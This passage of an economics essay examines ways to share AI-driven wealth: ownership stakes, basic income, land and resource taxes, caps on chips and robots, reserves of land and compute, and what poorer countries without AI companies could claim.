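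Trammell and Patel see a political reason to spread ownership, since it spreads power as well as income. If only income mattered, they say, the state might as well own everything, let competing AIs run the businesses, and share out the proceeds. But a share that its owner can't sell gives little power unless it carries a vote, and millions of small shareholders rarely vote together. Without a vote, such a share is much like a pension, and the company's managers could keep the profits instead of paying dividends.

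### Cash incomes

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It is easier to run than a system of shares, and a person with no savings could live on it from the first month. Growiec and colleagues report that trials have generally found little effect on how much people work and some improvement in their well-being, though no country has adopted one permanently. The trials took place in economies where most people worked and paid taxes, so they are weak evidence about a world where almost nobody does.

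The payment by itself does not change inequality as measured in their model. If one person has no income and another has $100,000, giving each of them $10,000 leaves the gap at $100,000. That seems a poor way to judge a payment that lets the first person eat, but it shows why the effect on inequality depends on who pays for it. American benefits rely heavily on payroll taxes, and OpenAI warns that automation could make this revenue collapse. Fortune (2026) reports that the company wants to shift taxes towards corporate income, capital gains and automated labour.

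The payment must also rise over time. If it stays at $10,000 while land prices grow by 30% a year with the rest of the economy, it buys only 7% as much land after ten years. Linking the payment to total capital income would prevent this, but the people who pay the tax would have an incentive to lobby for a slower rise.

### Land, energy and chips

Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But a tax can't take more than the land earns, or nobody will want to own it. About 5% of world income goes to natural resources, and taxing all of it away would raise about $6 trillion a year, or $750 per person. This amount would rise if AIs came to need far more land and minerals, which is when people would need the money most.

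Another proposal, described by Growiec and colleagues, comes from Thomas Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Countries would cap the production of chips and robots and confine AI-run industry to special zones. Companies would bid for permits to build, and the revenue would go to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". Because companies would pay before building anything, the charge would be harder to dodge than a tax on profits. The cap would also limit how much land and power machines use, which a tax does only indirectly. But every country that could build robots would have to respect the cap, and one that secretly broke it would gain a great deal.

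A state could also reserve the resources themselves. Each person would need the 740 square metres of wheat that feed them, plus 240 square metres of solar panels to supply the roughly 2.4 kilowatts of energy that the average person uses. For 8 billion people, that is about 5% of the world's land, though they would need extra land for water, homes and a varied diet. But a legislature could open the reserve to buyers, as Congress did with Native American land, and buyers would offer more for it every year.

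People could benefit from the reserve without farming it. The state could lease the land to the highest bidder and pay each person the rent from their plot. If AIs bid rents up a hundredfold, the payments would rise a hundredfold too, so each person could always afford to rent a similar plot. A fixed sum in dollars wouldn't protect them from rising rents.

The same could work for computing power if people had a right to a share of whatever capacity existed at the time, which they could use or rent out. Giving them actual chips would not work, because a chip that loses 30% of its value each year keeps only 17% of it after five years.

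### Countries without AI companies

Sanders's fund would belong to the American public and OpenAI's would pay American citizens, so a farmer in Malawi would get nothing from either. Growiec and colleagues point out that, for a country's own people, it makes no difference whether the income from machines goes to foreigners or to independent AIs. The country may even look more equal, because its richest potential owners live abroad.

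| What people there could claim | Who would pay | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Rent and taxes from land, mines and power | Companies that operate there | Their own government |
| Tax on AI services sold there | Foreign sellers and local buyers | Their own government, by blocking sales |
| Dividends from foreign shares | Foreign companies | Courts in the companies' home countries |
| A share of a worldwide capital tax | Countries with most of the capital | Only those countries |
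| Aid | Donor countries | Nobody |

The claims a government can enforce by itself are mostly small. Suppose a country of 50 million people spends $10 billion a year on foreign AI. A 10% tax would raise $1 billion a year, or $20 per person, and local customers would bear part of the tax. A country with minerals that AI companies can't easily find elsewhere could get much more, if its government controlled the mines and passed the money on to its people.

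A country can share in the profits of AI without building any by owning shares in foreign companies. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies, according to the Hindustan Times' *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund loses $30 billion in Q3 as* (2026). But a country of 50 million people would need $1 trillion of shares to pay each person $1,000 a year at a 5% return, and few poor countries could save even $100 billion.

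Those shares would also depend on other governments honoring them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western countries froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. Peaceful investors have much less to fear, but they can't do much if the country that holds their assets refuses to pay. Spreading investments over several countries reduces the risk, but not by much if only two or three have most of the AI industry.

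The remaining claims depend on generosity. Rich countries give about 0.3% of their national income in aid, less than half of the 0.7% target that the United Nations adopted in 1970. If their economies grew tenfold and they gave the same share, aid would be about $2 trillion a year, or about $300 for each person in the rest of the world. Trammell and Patel think full automation would make redistribution between countries more valuable, but they consider it even more utopian than a global capital tax. A treaty could promise every country part of the revenue from such a tax. The countries with the data centres would have to collect the tax, and if they stopped paying, the others could only withhold minerals and land or stop buying from them.
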